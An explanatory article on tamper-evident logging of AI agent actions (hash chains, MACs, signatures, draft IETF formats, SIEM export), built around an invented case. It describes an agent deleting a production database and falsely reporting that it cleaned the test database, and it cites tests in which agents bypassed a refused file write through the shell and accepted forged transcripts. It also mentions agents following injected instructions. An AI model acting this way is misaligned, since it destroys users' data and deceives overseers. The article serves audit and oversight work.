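# Tamper-evident records of AI system actions and their export to security monitoring tools

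## What a tamper-evident record of an AI system is for

A tamper-evident record of an AI system is a log of the requests the system received, the decisions it reached and the actions it took, kept in a form that lets a reader detect later changes. People consult it after something has gone wrong, often when the parties already disagree about what happened. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) traces the technique to secure audit logs that Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described in 1999. The paper argues that AI systems now take the kind of consequential, disputable actions that only human operators and cloud services used to take.

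A ledger, in this field, is an append-only sequence of entries, in which new entries go at the end and nobody rewrites the old ones. Each entry records one event, such as a tool call, an approval or a policy decision.

### Agents and harnesses

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a computer through tools. Coding agents, the most familiar kind, read files, write and run code, and call command-line programs. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) dates the first coding agents to around 2023 and their wide use to early 2025.

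The model by itself only produces text. A separate program, the harness, sends the model its instructions, looks in the reply for a request to use a tool (a tool call), runs the tool and returns the result to the model for the next round. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the harness as the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls. A report by United Nations University distinguishes the harness from the environment, meaning the files and databases the agent works on, and from the platform, the commercial or institutional channel through which people get the agent. Approvals and interruptions also pass through the harness, so it is the obvious place to keep a log, and usually the only one. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the sole writer of the record in all of them.

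The organisation that runs the agent is the operator. It normally holds the records as well.

### A constructed example

The following case is invented. A software firm stores orders for its customers and runs a coding agent for its own developers. On 12 November 2026 the agent's harness writes eight entries:

1. A developer asks the agent to clean out the test database and cites a ticket.
2. The agent reads the ticket, which asks for "the test database" to be emptied but gives no host name.
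3. The agent reads a configuration file to find the host. The file names `db-prod`, the production host.
4. The agent proposes a command that deletes the database `orders` on `db-prod`.
5. A policy check, a piece of software that compares proposed actions with the firm's rules, allows the command.
6. The harness runs the delete.
7. The database server returns a result: the command succeeded.
8. The agent reports to the developer that it has cleaned the test database.

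An hour later a customer's orders no longer load. The customer wants to know why, and the firm has the log.

### What ordinary logs look like

Most agents keep their logs in plain files. A common format is JSONL, in which each line is one self-contained record with named fields. Entry 6 might look like this:

```
{"id": 6, "time": "2026-11-12T14:03:20Z", "tool": "run_sql", "host": "db-prod", "command": "DROP DATABASE orders"}
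```

Anyone with permission to write to the file can open it in a text editor and change `db-prod` to `db-test`. The altered line looks as orderly as the original.

Real products work much like this. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stores its transcripts as unencrypted JSONL on the user's disk and by default deletes them after thirty days, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026); a command-line option turns the transcript off for a non-interactive run. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis of OpenClaw*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, by comparing disk images before and after each action. They found transcripts in a hidden folder in the user's home directory, with each tool call and its result stored as a pair under a shared identifier. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw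 only renames the transcript, so an examiner can still recover it. A separate runtime log records when each tool starts and ends, and a call that appears there but not in the transcript suggests that someone tampered with the transcript. However, OpenClaw's clean-up routine deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours, so an investigator who arrives on the third day probably can't make this comparison.

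Some changes to logs are innocent. The terminal agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) converts sessions from an older format when it finds them: it moves the messages to a new file, clears them from the old one and saves a backup. Innocent changes like this are a problem because they make a gap or a rewritten file in an ordinary log weak evidence of bad faith, or of anything else.

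### Who can change a log

The firm operating the system can alter the record because it controls the disk, and it may have a reason to. If entry 5 shows that the policy check relied on a rule the firm had promised its customer to remove, changing the entry would make the firm look better. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, quotes Brian Kuan, who wrote an open-source recorder for agents, as saying that a vendor who offers a prospective customer its own logs on trust "breaks the oldest rule in assurance". Kuan has a stake in this claim, hoping to sell an independent witnessing service, but auditing practice supports it. Even an honest firm cannot show the customer that it left entry 5 unchanged.

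If the operator runs the append-only storage that holds the log, outsiders still have to trust the operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about logs inside the operator's own trust domain, meaning the systems the operator controls, even though such logs may reveal tampering.

An intruder who takes over the machine on which the agent runs can also change the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider four attacks: editing an entry, deleting entries, reordering them, and forking the ledger, which means showing different histories to different people. They concede that none of their designs can guarantee that entries written after a full takeover are genuine. The designs can protect entries written before it.

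The third candidate is the agent itself. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, compare coding agents with operating systems, where the kernel, the protected core of the system, writes an audit trail that ordinary programs cannot alter. An agent runs by default with the full authority of the user who started it, which often includes permission to change its own log files. In their tests on three command-line agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI), a file write that the file tool refused went through when the agent used the shell instead. All three also accepted a forged transcript record as a genuine user message when they resumed a session. These experiments tested whether a barrier holds and did not measure how often agents alter their logs in practice. An agent would not need bad intentions to do so, since one asked by a developer to free some disk space might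 well delete old transcripts.

Storing the log outside the harness solves part of this problem. Anthropic's managed service does this with a log it calls the session. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the session as an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result, from which one can reconstruct a whole run. The engineers moved the log largely so that a new harness could pick up after a crash. The harness still supplies the entries, so a reader depends on it for what they contain.

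### The basic terms

A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if the data changes. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning `2cf24dba` and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning `185f8db3`. If the customer in the example had received the hash of entry 6 on the day, they could immediately detect a later change from `db-prod` to `db-test`. A hash stored only beside the entry on the firm's disk gives much less protection, because whoever edits the entry can compute a new hash to match.

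A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that a program computes from the data and a secret key. The entry *message authentication code (MAC)* in the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes it as a checksum that detects both accidental and intentional changes. If the harness and a log server share a key, the server can check that entry 6 arrived unaltered. But the server could have made the same tag itself, so a MAC cannot prove to others who created a message, as TechTarget's *message authentication code (MAC)* explains.

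A digital signature removes that ambiguity. The signer makes the tag with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The customer could check a signature on entry 6 without receiving a secret from the firm or gaining the ability to sign entries itself.

A record is tamper-evident if a check can reveal later changes to it, much as the seal on a medicine bottle shows that someone has opened the bottle but doesn't stop them. A tamper-proof record would be one that nobody can change at all. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) examines the typical claim "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" and says that an auditor could not establish the tamper-proof part even with every record available. A clean check is evidence that nobody changed the log, not that nobody could have. NIST uses an intermediate term, *tamper resistant*, for processes that make alterations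 difficult or costly. Tamper evidence also does not prevent an AI system from doing harm, such as damaging a database. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* leaves that to access control, sandboxing and similar measures.

Integrity means that recorded entries have not changed since someone wrote them. NIST's *data integrity* entry gives nearly the same definition but counts only unauthorized changes. A MAC or signature is made slightly after the entry is written, and NIST's *Integrity authentication* entry covers only changes made after that point, so an entry that the harness altered before signing would pass every check.

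Completeness means that the ledger holds every relevant event. If the harness had never written entry 5, the other seven entries could be intact, but a reader would find no sign of a policy check. Zhao points out that financial auditors have long tested separately whether the recorded events happened and whether every event was recorded. Integrity establishes neither, because an intact ledger can lack entries or contain false ones. Entry 8 is a mild example, since it preserves exactly what the agent reported, but the report was wrong.

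Finally, a security information and event management (SIEM) system collects logs from many sources, lets analysts search them and raises alerts. NIST's *Security Information and Event Management (SIEM) Tool* entry emphasizes that the data is presented through a single interface. In the example, a SIEM could store the agent's entries alongside the database server's log and raise an alert whenever an agent sends a delete command to `db-prod`.

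### What an investigator asks

None of the eight entries looks alarming alone. Reading a configuration file is routine, and so is deleting a database that someone has asked to have emptied. Bindschaedler and colleagues say of agents generally that the unit of harm is a sequence, and an investigator therefore has to ask how the entries fit together:

- Did the harness run at entry 6 exactly what the agent proposed at entry 4?
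- Why did the configuration file at entry 3 name the production host, and who last changed it?
- Which version of which rule did the policy check apply at entry 5, and did the check look at the host or only at the type of command?
- No entry shows a human approval. Did nobody approve the delete, or did the harness fail to record the approval?
- Did the result at entry 7 contain anything that should have told the agent it was on the wrong host?
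- Has anyone changed, removed or added an entry since 12 November?

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe an auditor's task more generally as establishing what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence deserves trust. They warn that a policy question cannot be answered if the record lacks a field the question depends on, however many other events the log contains. If the harness saved only the word "allow" in entry 5, without the rule, nobody can tell from the ledger whether the check worked as intended.

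### Debugging traces, audit records and security monitoring

Developers read debugging traces, usually to find out why an agent behaved oddly. In the example, they would want the full text the model received before entry 4. Tools such as LangSmith and Langfuse serve this purpose. Bindschaedler and colleagues observe that these tools are designed on the assumption that logs can change and that one party both produces and reads them. Those assumptions are reasonable among colleagues. A trace has to survive a crash but little else, and its owners may delete some or all of it once the bug is fixed.

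The readers of an audit record may be a customer, an insurer, or perhaps a court. None of them were present, and some may suspect the operator, so the record has to withstand someone with both the access and the motive to change it. It also has to include details a developer might skip. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, then rewrites the message and gets human approval on the second attempt. An auditor with a log of only the final email could not tell a clean run from a retry that got around the policy. Only two of the approaches they surveyed made tampering with records detectable.

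Security monitoring lets analysts intervene while an incident is still happening, and software usually reads the logs first. It has to handle large volumes of logs with little delay. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, an autonomous agent took roughly 17,600 actions over five days. Zorz calculates that a person reading one action a minute would need twelve days to read them all. An alert about entry 4 is most useful if it arrives before entry 6. Attackers may also try to cut off the logs, so monitoring should raise an alert when an agent that is still working suddenly stops producing them.

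One set of entries can serve all three uses. For example, the harness writes entry 6 as the delete command runs. Logging software links it to entry 5 by storing that entry's hash inside it, and signs it. At intervals, the firm gives the hash of the latest entry to outsiders, who keep it where the firm cannot alter it. The firm stores the full entries for as long as its contracts and the law require, and exports a copy to its SIEM, where detection rules and analysts search it together with logs from other systems. When the customer complains, an investigator checks the stored entries against the hash the outsiders hold and compares them with the database server's log from 14:03.

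## What each entry records

The one-line version of entry 6 gives a time, a tool, a host and a command. It shows that a delete went to `db-prod` but leaves most of the investigator's other questions unanswered. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose that each action should leave a single record with eight fields, which follow the action from the model's proposal to its consequences. The fields are intent, policy evaluation, human approval, execution, effects, context provenance, code provenance and delegation provenance. Provenance means where something came from.

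### Entry 6 in full

With all eight fields, entry 6 might look like this (the hashes are shortened):

```
{
  "id": 6,
  "time": "2026-11-12T14:03:20Z",
  "intent": {"tool": "run_sql", "host": "db-prod",
             "command": "DROP DATABASE orders"},
  "policy_evaluation": {"rule": "cleanup-commands", "version": 14,
                        "verdict": "allow"},
  "human_approval": {"requested": false},
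  "execution": {"host": "db-prod", "command": "DROP DATABASE orders"},
  "effects": {"status": "success", "removed": "orders"},
  "context_provenance": {
    "sources": [{"entry": 2, "item": "ticket", "sha256": "71d0..."},
                {"entry": 3, "item": "config file", "sha256": "c4e9..."}],
    "environment": "production"},
  "code_provenance": {"harness": "0b6a...", "run_sql_wrapper": "e813..."},
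  "delegation_provenance": {"requesting_agent": null}
}
```

Entry 6 repeats some information from entries 2 to 5 and entry 7 so that a reader who receives only entry 6 can still judge the action. Its effects field contains the database server's answer, so the harness must wait for that answer before it puts the entry into a fixed encoding and computes a hash.

The use of each field is easiest to see by removing it from entry 6, along with any copy elsewhere in the ledger.

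The intent field records the tool and arguments the model proposed. An investigator needs it to tell whether the model specified `db-prod` or the harness filled in that host as a default. The execution field records the command the tool received. Without it, the investigator knows what the model proposed but can't establish that this command ran. Here the two fields match, so the investigator can stop suspecting that the harness changed the command and examine the model's input instead.

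The effects field holds the return value, the change in state or the error. Bindschaedler and colleagues restrict it to the observable outcome and leave out the agent's interpretation. If the effects field and entry 7 were both missing, the only account of the outcome would be entry 8, in which the agent reports that it cleaned the test database.

The policy evaluation lists the checks applied to the proposal, each check's verdict (allow, deny, or escalate to a person), and the version of the policy in force. Without this record, the customer can't find out whether the firm was still using the rule it had promised to remove. The version number matters as much as the verdict because the firm may have edited the rule after 12 November.

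The human approval field records whether anyone authorized the action, who did so, when, and the wording of the prompt they saw. The wording matters because a developer who clicks "yes" under "Clean the test database?" has not knowingly approved deleting `orders` on `db-prod`. In the example, the harness asked nobody for approval, and the entry records this explicitly. If the field were absent, an investigator couldn't tell whether nobody had approved the action or the harness had failed to log the approval. Nian and colleagues face the same ambiguity when measuring how much of a run a log covers. They suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, but treat the problem as open.

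Context provenance records the documents and tool outputs that informed the action, a hash of each, and the environment in which the action ran. Without it, nobody can say with confidence why the agent chose `db-prod`. The configuration file may have changed since the agent read it, and comparing the current file with the recorded hash shows whether it has.

Code provenance holds hashes of the agent software, its tool wrappers and any add-on packages. Without them, the firm can't tell whether it ran the version it had tested or whether a compromised package had altered a wrapper. The list leaves out the model itself, which is a gap because a provider can update a hosted model without changing any of the firm's hashes.

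The delegation provenance field is filled in when one agent hands a task to another. It records the requesting agent's identity, the hash of the parent entry in that agent's own log, and how much authority that agent passed on. In the example, a developer asked directly, so the field is empty. If the entry omitted the field, a reader couldn't rule out that another agent had passed the task along.

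Bindschaedler and colleagues tested whether such fields help an investigator by planting failures in synthetic logs and asking the same questions of plain and structured versions. In one scenario, an agent had followed malicious instructions in a document. A text search for policy checks returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a query on the policy field returned only the relevant entry. A text search for delegation returned 13 matches, again with one relevant. In another scenario, which resembles the running example, an agent hit production by mistake. A search for "staging" returned two entries, while a query on the environment field returned the relevant one. The gap is likely smaller in real incidents, because the researchers wrote both the failures and the queries, and an experienced investigator would probably search plain logs with something better than one keyword. The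 structured entries took 476 bytes each, against 272 for the plain ones. When the researchers replayed five real traces from a coding agent, they found no approval or delegation events, which suggests that some of the eight fields will often be empty.

### Which fields are enough

Nian and colleagues start from the other end. They take the verdict that an auditor has to deliver, split it into five parts and ask what evidence each part needs. This gives five dimensions of auditability:

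- *Action recoverability*: the record contains the actions that matter, with enough detail to reconstruct them. A log that notes a database call but omits the query covers the action without making it recoverable.
- *Lifecycle coverage*: the record includes the phases around an action, such as retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs.
- *Policy checkability*: a reader can determine mechanically, from the record, whether the action complied with a stated policy.
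- *Responsibility attribution*: the record traces the chain from the user through the agent and its tools to the service that acted.
- *Evidence integrity*: the record has protection against later changes, on a scale that runs from none through append-only and hash-chained to signed.

The other four depend on integrity, since an auditor can't rely on a field that someone may have rewritten. In the Flight Recorder, integrity comes from how the software links and signs the entries, not from any of the eight fields. None of the fields marks a retry, so a reader has to infer one from the order of the entries.

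The third dimension leads to a small theorem. Nian and colleagues consider structural policies, meaning rules that a machine can check, such as a rule that a certain tool requires prior approval from the user. Checking such a policy $\pi$ against a ledger $\mathcal{L}$ has three possible results: comply, violate, or undecidable, written $\bot$. Let $F_\pi$ be the set of fields that the decision requires, and let $S_\pi$ be the steps of the run whose records could contribute to it, with at least one such step. Then:

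$$\text{if some } f \in F_\pi \text{ is missing from the record of every step in } S_\pi, \text{ then } \pi(\mathcal{L}) = \bot.$$

Under the rule "a person must approve any delete on a production host", deciding whether the firm complied at entry 6 requires the command, the environment and the approval. If the harness has no approval field in any kind of entry, it writes the same entries whether or not a developer approved the delete, however many events it logs. Any method that reads only the ledger must then give the same answer in both cases, and a definite answer would be wrong in one of them. Adding an approval field would help distinguish the two cases.

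Nian and colleagues concede that this is "not a deep result", and the word "required" limits it. If the ledger shows that no delete touched a production host, the firm complied with the rule, and an approval field isn't needed to establish that. The proposition is most useful to log designers, because it means choosing the policies before the fields. It covers only structural rules. Zhao gives "discloses no identifying information" as an example of a rule that depends on meaning, and a list of fields isn't enough to determine whether such a rule was followed.

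Recording most of the necessary fields adds little delay. Nian and colleagues measured the delay from Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run and logs the tool, full arguments, output, time and policy decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, whereas a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to reply. Responsibility was harder to record, and Aegis captured the immediate executor and the session but not the full chain of requests behind them.

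### Two draft formats

If every vendor chooses its own fields, an auditor has to learn each vendor's log separately. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has received several proposals for common rules. These are Internet-Drafts, which are not binding and expire after six months unless someone updates or replaces them. Zhao points out that a capitalized MUST in a draft is a requirement only for implementations of that draft and creates no legal duty.

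In *Agent Audit Trail*, Sharif (2026) proposes a complete record format. Version 01, dated 19 August 2026, requires twelve fields: identifiers for the record, agent and session; the agent's version; the time; the type of action and its details; the outcome; a trust level (reflecting how strongly others have verified the agent's identity); two links to the previous record; and the record's phase (whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action). Sharif submitted the draft as an individual, and this version expires on 19 February 2027.

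The AI Identity Management System (AIMS) has gone further in the IETF's process. It began as a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. The IETF's working group on workload identity adopted that draft, and AIMS replaced it in September 2026, starting again at version 00. AIMS is mainly about how agents prove who they are and obtain permissions, but one section covers logging. The July text of its predecessor, on the website of the IETF (2026), requires audit events to record at least:

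1. the authenticated identifier of the agent;
2. the user or system on whose behalf it acts, if there is one;
3. the resource or tool;
4. the action requested and the authorization decision;
5. a timestamp and an identifier that links the event to the transaction or request;
6. any security assessment or risk state that influenced the decision;
7. any later revocation or remedial step, with its cause.

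Zhao, working from the September version, also counts seven. Set against the eight fields of the Flight Recorder, the two drafts look like this:

| Flight Recorder field | Agent Audit Trail | AIMS minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Tool name; arguments only as a hash | Action requested; arguments not required |
| Policy evaluation | Outcome; reference to the policy optional | Authorization decision and risk state |
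| Human approval | Optional field for human overrides | No separate field |
| Execution | No separate field | No separate field |
| Effects | Outcome; tool's response as a hash | Not required |
| Context provenance | Optional hash of the input | Not required |
| Code provenance | Agent version; model and tool versions optional | Not required |
| Delegation provenance | Receiving agent, its trust level, hash of the task | User or system behind the agent |

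How arguments are recorded matters most for the running example. Sharif keeps them out of the record to protect personal data, so an auditor reading entry 6 in this format would see only `run_sql`, a success and a hash. If the firm has kept the command in a separate store, the auditor can hash it and compare. If the firm has lost it, the auditor can only guess, by hashing the delete command with `db-prod` and then with `db-test` to see which one matches. Guessing might work for a short command whose encoding the auditor knows, but it wouldn't work for a long email.

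AIMS doesn't require the arguments in any form. Zhao criticizes the seven minimum fields for leaving out the values that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email, and suggests adding the exact arguments. An entry for an authorized delete through `run_sql` could include all seven fields without naming the host or the database, because the third field can be either a resource or a tool. Nobody could then tell from the ledger whether the agent had broken a rule about production hosts.

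AIMS, the IETF text, is the stricter of the two on approvals. It does not accept a confirmation in the agent's own interface as sufficient authorization. The confirmation has to lead to a grant, a permission that a separate authorization server issues. Zhao illustrates the difference with two invented emails. For the first, the agent's log names a grant, and the server's log shows that a user approved the same recipient and attachment three seconds before the agent sent the email. For the second, which went to a press address, the agent's log holds only a click in the chat window, and the server has no matching grant. The click would fill an approval field, but it wouldn't show that anyone had authorized that attachment for that recipient. Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise recommend that the approval field carry a signature or token tied to the specific action.

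The record phase is new in Sharif's August version. Under the March version, software could write every entry after the event, so an "allow" in the log didn't show that a check had come first. The August version requires software to log denied and escalated decisions before the action in question. For systems that European law classes as high-risk, it also requires two records for each change to the outside world, one with the decision and one with the result. Sharif describes the earlier record as proof that the decision preceded the action. This seems too strong, since the harness supplies the label and could write it late. A timestamp from an outside authority, which the draft makes optional, would let an auditor compare the decision's time with the database server's log.

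Both drafts call for tamper evidence. AIMS doesn't prescribe a method, while Sharif specifies a hash chain and optional signatures. A third proposal, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), is in progress and was updated in September. A firm that adopts any of these formats now will probably have to convert its records later.

### Whether to record the model's reasoning

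Many models write out intermediate steps before they propose an action. Suppose that before entry 4 the agent wrote that the configuration file listed only one host, which must therefore be the test host. Or suppose it wrote that `db-prod` was clearly a production host but that the ticket told it to go ahead. All eight entries could be the same in both cases, but the firm would need different fixes. It should correct the configuration file in the first case, while in the second it has an agent that recognized the danger and carried on. The forensic argument for keeping reasoning traces is that they may be the only part of the log that distinguishes the two cases.

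Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of the intent field. They argue that reasoning traces vary between providers and model versions, that they raise privacy and intellectual property problems, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to log them. The first reason is the weakest, because an investigator usually needs the trace from one run and doesn't need to compare it with another provider's. The other two are more serious. A trace can repeat whatever the model has read, including customers' data, and a firm can't waive its provider's terms on its own.

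When investigators do get a trace, they should check it against the other entries, because a trace is text that the model produced, and the model may have acted on something it never wrote down. For example, if the agent wrote that the file listed only one host, the investigator can use the hash in the context field to find the right version of the file and see whether that is true.

How much it matters that the ledger omits the reasoning depends on what the ledger is for. The customer can learn whether the firm applied a forbidden rule without reading the reasoning. The omission matters much more to the firm's own engineers, who have to prevent the next deletion. Sharif offers an optional hash of the reasoning as a compromise. The firm could later use the hash to show that a trace it presents is the same text it hashed at the time, but the hash is of little use if the firm has deleted the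 trace.

### Entries from before the run

The agent's reasoning might explain why it proposed the delete, but not why the firm was running a check that allowed it. Someone wrote that rule and someone approved it, perhaps months earlier. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a ledger that goes back that far, covering a model's whole life from the selection of training data through evaluation and deployment to monitoring and incidents.

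Software generates much of the record. Training scripts record when fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) starts and which version of the data it uses, and deployment tools record which model went live with which prompts and settings. People write the rest. An approval authorizes, for example, a dataset or a release. A risk waiver permits a departure from the normal controls under stated conditions. In an attestation, someone vouches for a statement, such as that an evaluation was complete. Each of these human-written entries records the person responsible, their reasons, and the models or deployments it applies to. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version that lets compliance staff add such entries from the command line without changing the application's code.

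Suppose a manager at the firm had signed a waiver in September exempting cleanup commands from the host check until the end of the year. The "allow" at entry 5 would look like a software fault to an investigator who had only the November entries. An investigator who also had the waiver would know who had accepted the risk and what reason they gave.

Nian and colleagues object that this ledger follows the life of the model and omits much of what an agent does at runtime, such as its tool calls, retries and handoffs to other agents. They present their framework as a complement to the ledger, and the two kinds of record can be linked if they share identifiers. Ojewale and colleagues put a model identifier and a deployment identifier in every event. The Flight Recorder's eight fields include neither, so the firm would have to add both to entry 6 before anyone could look up which approvals and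 waivers applied on 12 November.

Even then, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, the ledger records the order of events, not their causes. A waiver in September and a deletion in November may be unrelated. To find out, the investigator would still have to read version 14 of the cleanup rule and see whether it checked the host.

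## Linking and signing entries

Before relying on entry 6, or on version 14 of the cleanup rule, an investigator needs some assurance that nobody has edited it since November. Logging software usually provides this by linking the entries with hashes and then tagging or signing the links with a key. Hashes alone expose accidental and careless edits, but without a key, someone could change an entry and avoid detection by recomputing the hashes with a short script.

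### Turning an entry into bytes

A hash function works on bytes, but a log entry is a set of named fields, and the same fields can turn into different bytes. These two lines of JSON, the text format used for the entries so far, hold the same data:

```
{"id": 6, "tool": "run_sql"}
{"tool":"run_sql","id":6}
```

Field order and the spaces between fields have no meaning in JSON, but two versions of an entry that differ only in these ways have unrelated SHA-256 hashes. If the harness hashed one version and a database later returned the other, a check would wrongly report tampering.

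A canonical encoding allows exactly one sequence of bytes for each entry. RFC 8785, a 2020 specification, defines one for JSON. It removes optional spaces, sorts fields by name, and prescribes how to write every number and special character. Sharif's Agent Audit Trail requires it and forbids alternatives, because programs with different rules would compute different hashes for the same entry. RFC 8785 treats all numbers as floating-point values, which can't represent every whole number above about nine quadrillion, so long numeric identifiers should be stored as text. CBOR, a binary format similar to JSON, has a deterministic form with comparable rules. It is more compact and can hold hashes as raw bytes, but people need a tool to read it.

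Some products don't follow a published encoding. Bernstein's *HMAC-chained audit log* documents the log of an orchestrator, a program that hands out tasks to AI agents. It sketches an encoding that uses Python's standard JSON function with sorted fields. By default, that function puts a space after each comma and colon. This works as long as the same software writes and checks the log, but an auditor's checker built on RFC 8785 would report a mismatch on every line.

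### Building and checking the chain

Let $e_i$ be the encoded bytes of entry $i$, $H$ a hash function such as SHA-256, and $\|$ the joining of two byte sequences end to end. The hash of each entry then covers the hash before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

The starting value $h_0$ is arbitrary, and a block of zeros will do. At entry 6, the harness encodes the entry, puts $h_5$ in front of the bytes, and hashes the whole to get $h_6$. It writes the entry to the file with $h_5$ attached and keeps $h_6$ for use in entry 7. With invented hashes, the second half of the ledger looks like this:

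```
entry 5   previous: 3be0...   hash: a81c...
entry 6   previous: a81c...   hash: 5d27...
entry 7   previous: 5d27...   hash: f09b...
entry 8   previous: f09b...   hash: 16e4...
```

The latest hash, `16e4...`, is the chain head, and it depends on all eight entries. Nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so nobody can construct a different history that ends in the same head. Sharif instead makes the previous hash a field of the record and hashes the whole record, which has the same effect.

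To check the ledger, a verifier starts at entry 1, recomputes each entry's hash and compares it with the copy stored in the next entry. Sharif's procedure also requires that no timestamp be earlier than the previous one and that each record include its predecessor's identifier.

Suppose someone changes `db-prod` to `db-test` in entry 6 and touches nothing else. The verifier computes a new hash for entry 6, say `c3f2...`, finds the old hash, `5d27...`, in entry 7, and reports a break between them. It can't recover the original host, or tell whether a person or a faulty disk made the change. If the file stores only the previous hashes, as in Sharif's format, no entry holds the hash of entry 8, the last one, so anyone could reword the agent's final report without breaking a link.

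An editor who understands the chain can hide a change by recomputing the hashes. After changing entry 6, they compute its new hash and write it into entry 7, then compute the new hash of entry 7 and write that into entry 8. The altered ledger then passes every check. The editor needs only the file and the hash function, which is public, and an ordinary laptop could repair a million later entries in seconds. The chain is still useful because it condenses the ledger into one short value. A customer who had received `16e4...` on 12 November would see that the rewritten ledger ends in a different hash.

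### Deletion, reordering and a missing end

Most other edits are also detectable if the editor does not recompute the hashes. Deleting entry 5 leaves entry 6 pointing to `a81c...`, which no longer matches the entry before it. Inserting a forged approval between entries 5 and 6 breaks the link into entry 6. Swapping entries 4 and 5 breaks three links, because entries 4, 5 and 6 each now follow the wrong entry.

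Removing entries from the end of the ledger doesn't break the links between the remaining ones. If someone removes entries 6, 7 and 8, the first five read as if the policy check allowed the delete and the agent then stopped. This is the easiest edit to make, and probably the most tempting, since someone who has just done damage wants to remove the newest entries.

Sharif's format ends each session with a closing record, so a ledger without one looks suspicious, but a crash has the same effect. In a chain without keys, the editor can also write a new closing record after entry 5. Crashes sometimes leave other signs. According to Bernstein, if the operating system kills the logger mid-write, the last line is usually incomplete JSON, which the checking software reports separately from a failed tag.

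### What a key adds

With a secret key $k$, the logger can store a MAC beside each entry:

$$t_i = \mathrm{MAC}_k(h_i)$$

Because $h_i$ depends on every earlier entry, one valid tag authenticates the whole ledger up to that point. Someone who edits entry 6 can recompute the hashes but can't compute the matching tags without the key.

In Bernstein, each tag covers its entry and the previous tag. When a check fails, the software lists the file and line. A wrong tag means someone edited the entry, while a wrong previous tag points to a deletion or a change of order. The guide suggests running the check every fifteen minutes. The key is stored outside the log directory, so permission to write logs doesn't include access to the key. On Linux and similar systems, Bernstein refuses to start if other accounts on the machine can read the key file.

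This protection doesn't cover programs that run under Bernstein's own account. If a coding agent's shell commands run under that account, the agent could read the key, perhaps by following instructions in a malicious document. The firm would do better to run the logger under a separate account or on another machine.

Anyone who can check a message authentication code (MAC) can also forge one, so a MAC is better suited to a firm protecting its own log from intruders than to a firm that must convince a customer the log has not been altered.

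The logger can instead sign $h_i$ to convince the customer. Sharif's format uses ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme based on elliptic curves. A signature can't cover itself, so the software signs the record without its signature field. The hash in the next record covers the complete record, including the signature, so nobody can swap or remove one signature without breaking a link.

However, Sharif makes signatures optional, and the March version tells the verifier to check them "if signatures are present". Someone editing the file could strip every signature and recompute the links, and the file would still pass verification. The verifier therefore has to know from some other source that the ledger should carry signatures.

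A larger problem is that the firm normally holds its own private key, so it can edit entry 6, recompute the chain and sign everything again. The new signature shows that the firm signed this version, but not that it never signed another. A signature binds the firm only once somebody else has a copy. If the customer had received a signed entry 6 on the day, the firm could not plausibly disown it later, a property that cryptographers call nonrepudiation. A hardware security module, which signs without releasing the key, stops an intruder from stealing the key, but whoever controls the machine can still use the module to sign a rewritten ledger.

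Another option is to have an outside service hold the signing key. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) presents K-Veritas, a tool that ties published results to the computation behind them and can also record AI agents' actions. The service signs the opening of the session. The harness then adds a hash-linked entry before each designated action takes effect, and the service signs the last link at the end. The service receives only hashes, which don't reveal what the agent did.

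After that closing signature, the firm can't alter the ledger without the service's key. Before then, only the opening is signed, so someone who controls the machine could rewrite the entries so far and then request the closing signature as usual. This window lasts minutes for the eight-entry run, but an agent that works for weeks would need signatures along the way. Keita and Homan concede that anyone who stole the service's key could produce valid records of anything, and that their software can't withstand a compromised operating system.

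| Protection | Who can check it | Who could rewrite entry 6 and still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain alone | Anyone with the file | Anyone who can write to the file |
| MAC | Anyone with the secret key | Anyone with the secret key and write access |
| Signature with the firm's key | Anyone with the public key | The firm, or an intruder who can use its private key |
| Outside signature at the close | Anyone with the public key | Before the close, whoever controls the harness; afterwards, only someone who can use the outside key |

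### Forward security

Bernstein uses one secret key for the whole chain. To change the key, the operator stops the software, archives the old chain and starts a new one. The guide recommends doing this about once a year or after a compromise. Someone who copied the key just before a yearly change could rewrite a year of entries. The guide also advises keeping the old key with the archive so that the tags can still be checked, but anyone who obtains both can rewrite the archive.

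Forward security limits the damage from a stolen key, because a thief who has today's key cannot use it to forge yesterday's entries. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed it for audit logs in a 1997 technical report. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) extended the idea to secret-key cryptography more generally, building on generators that turn one short secret into a long series of keys.

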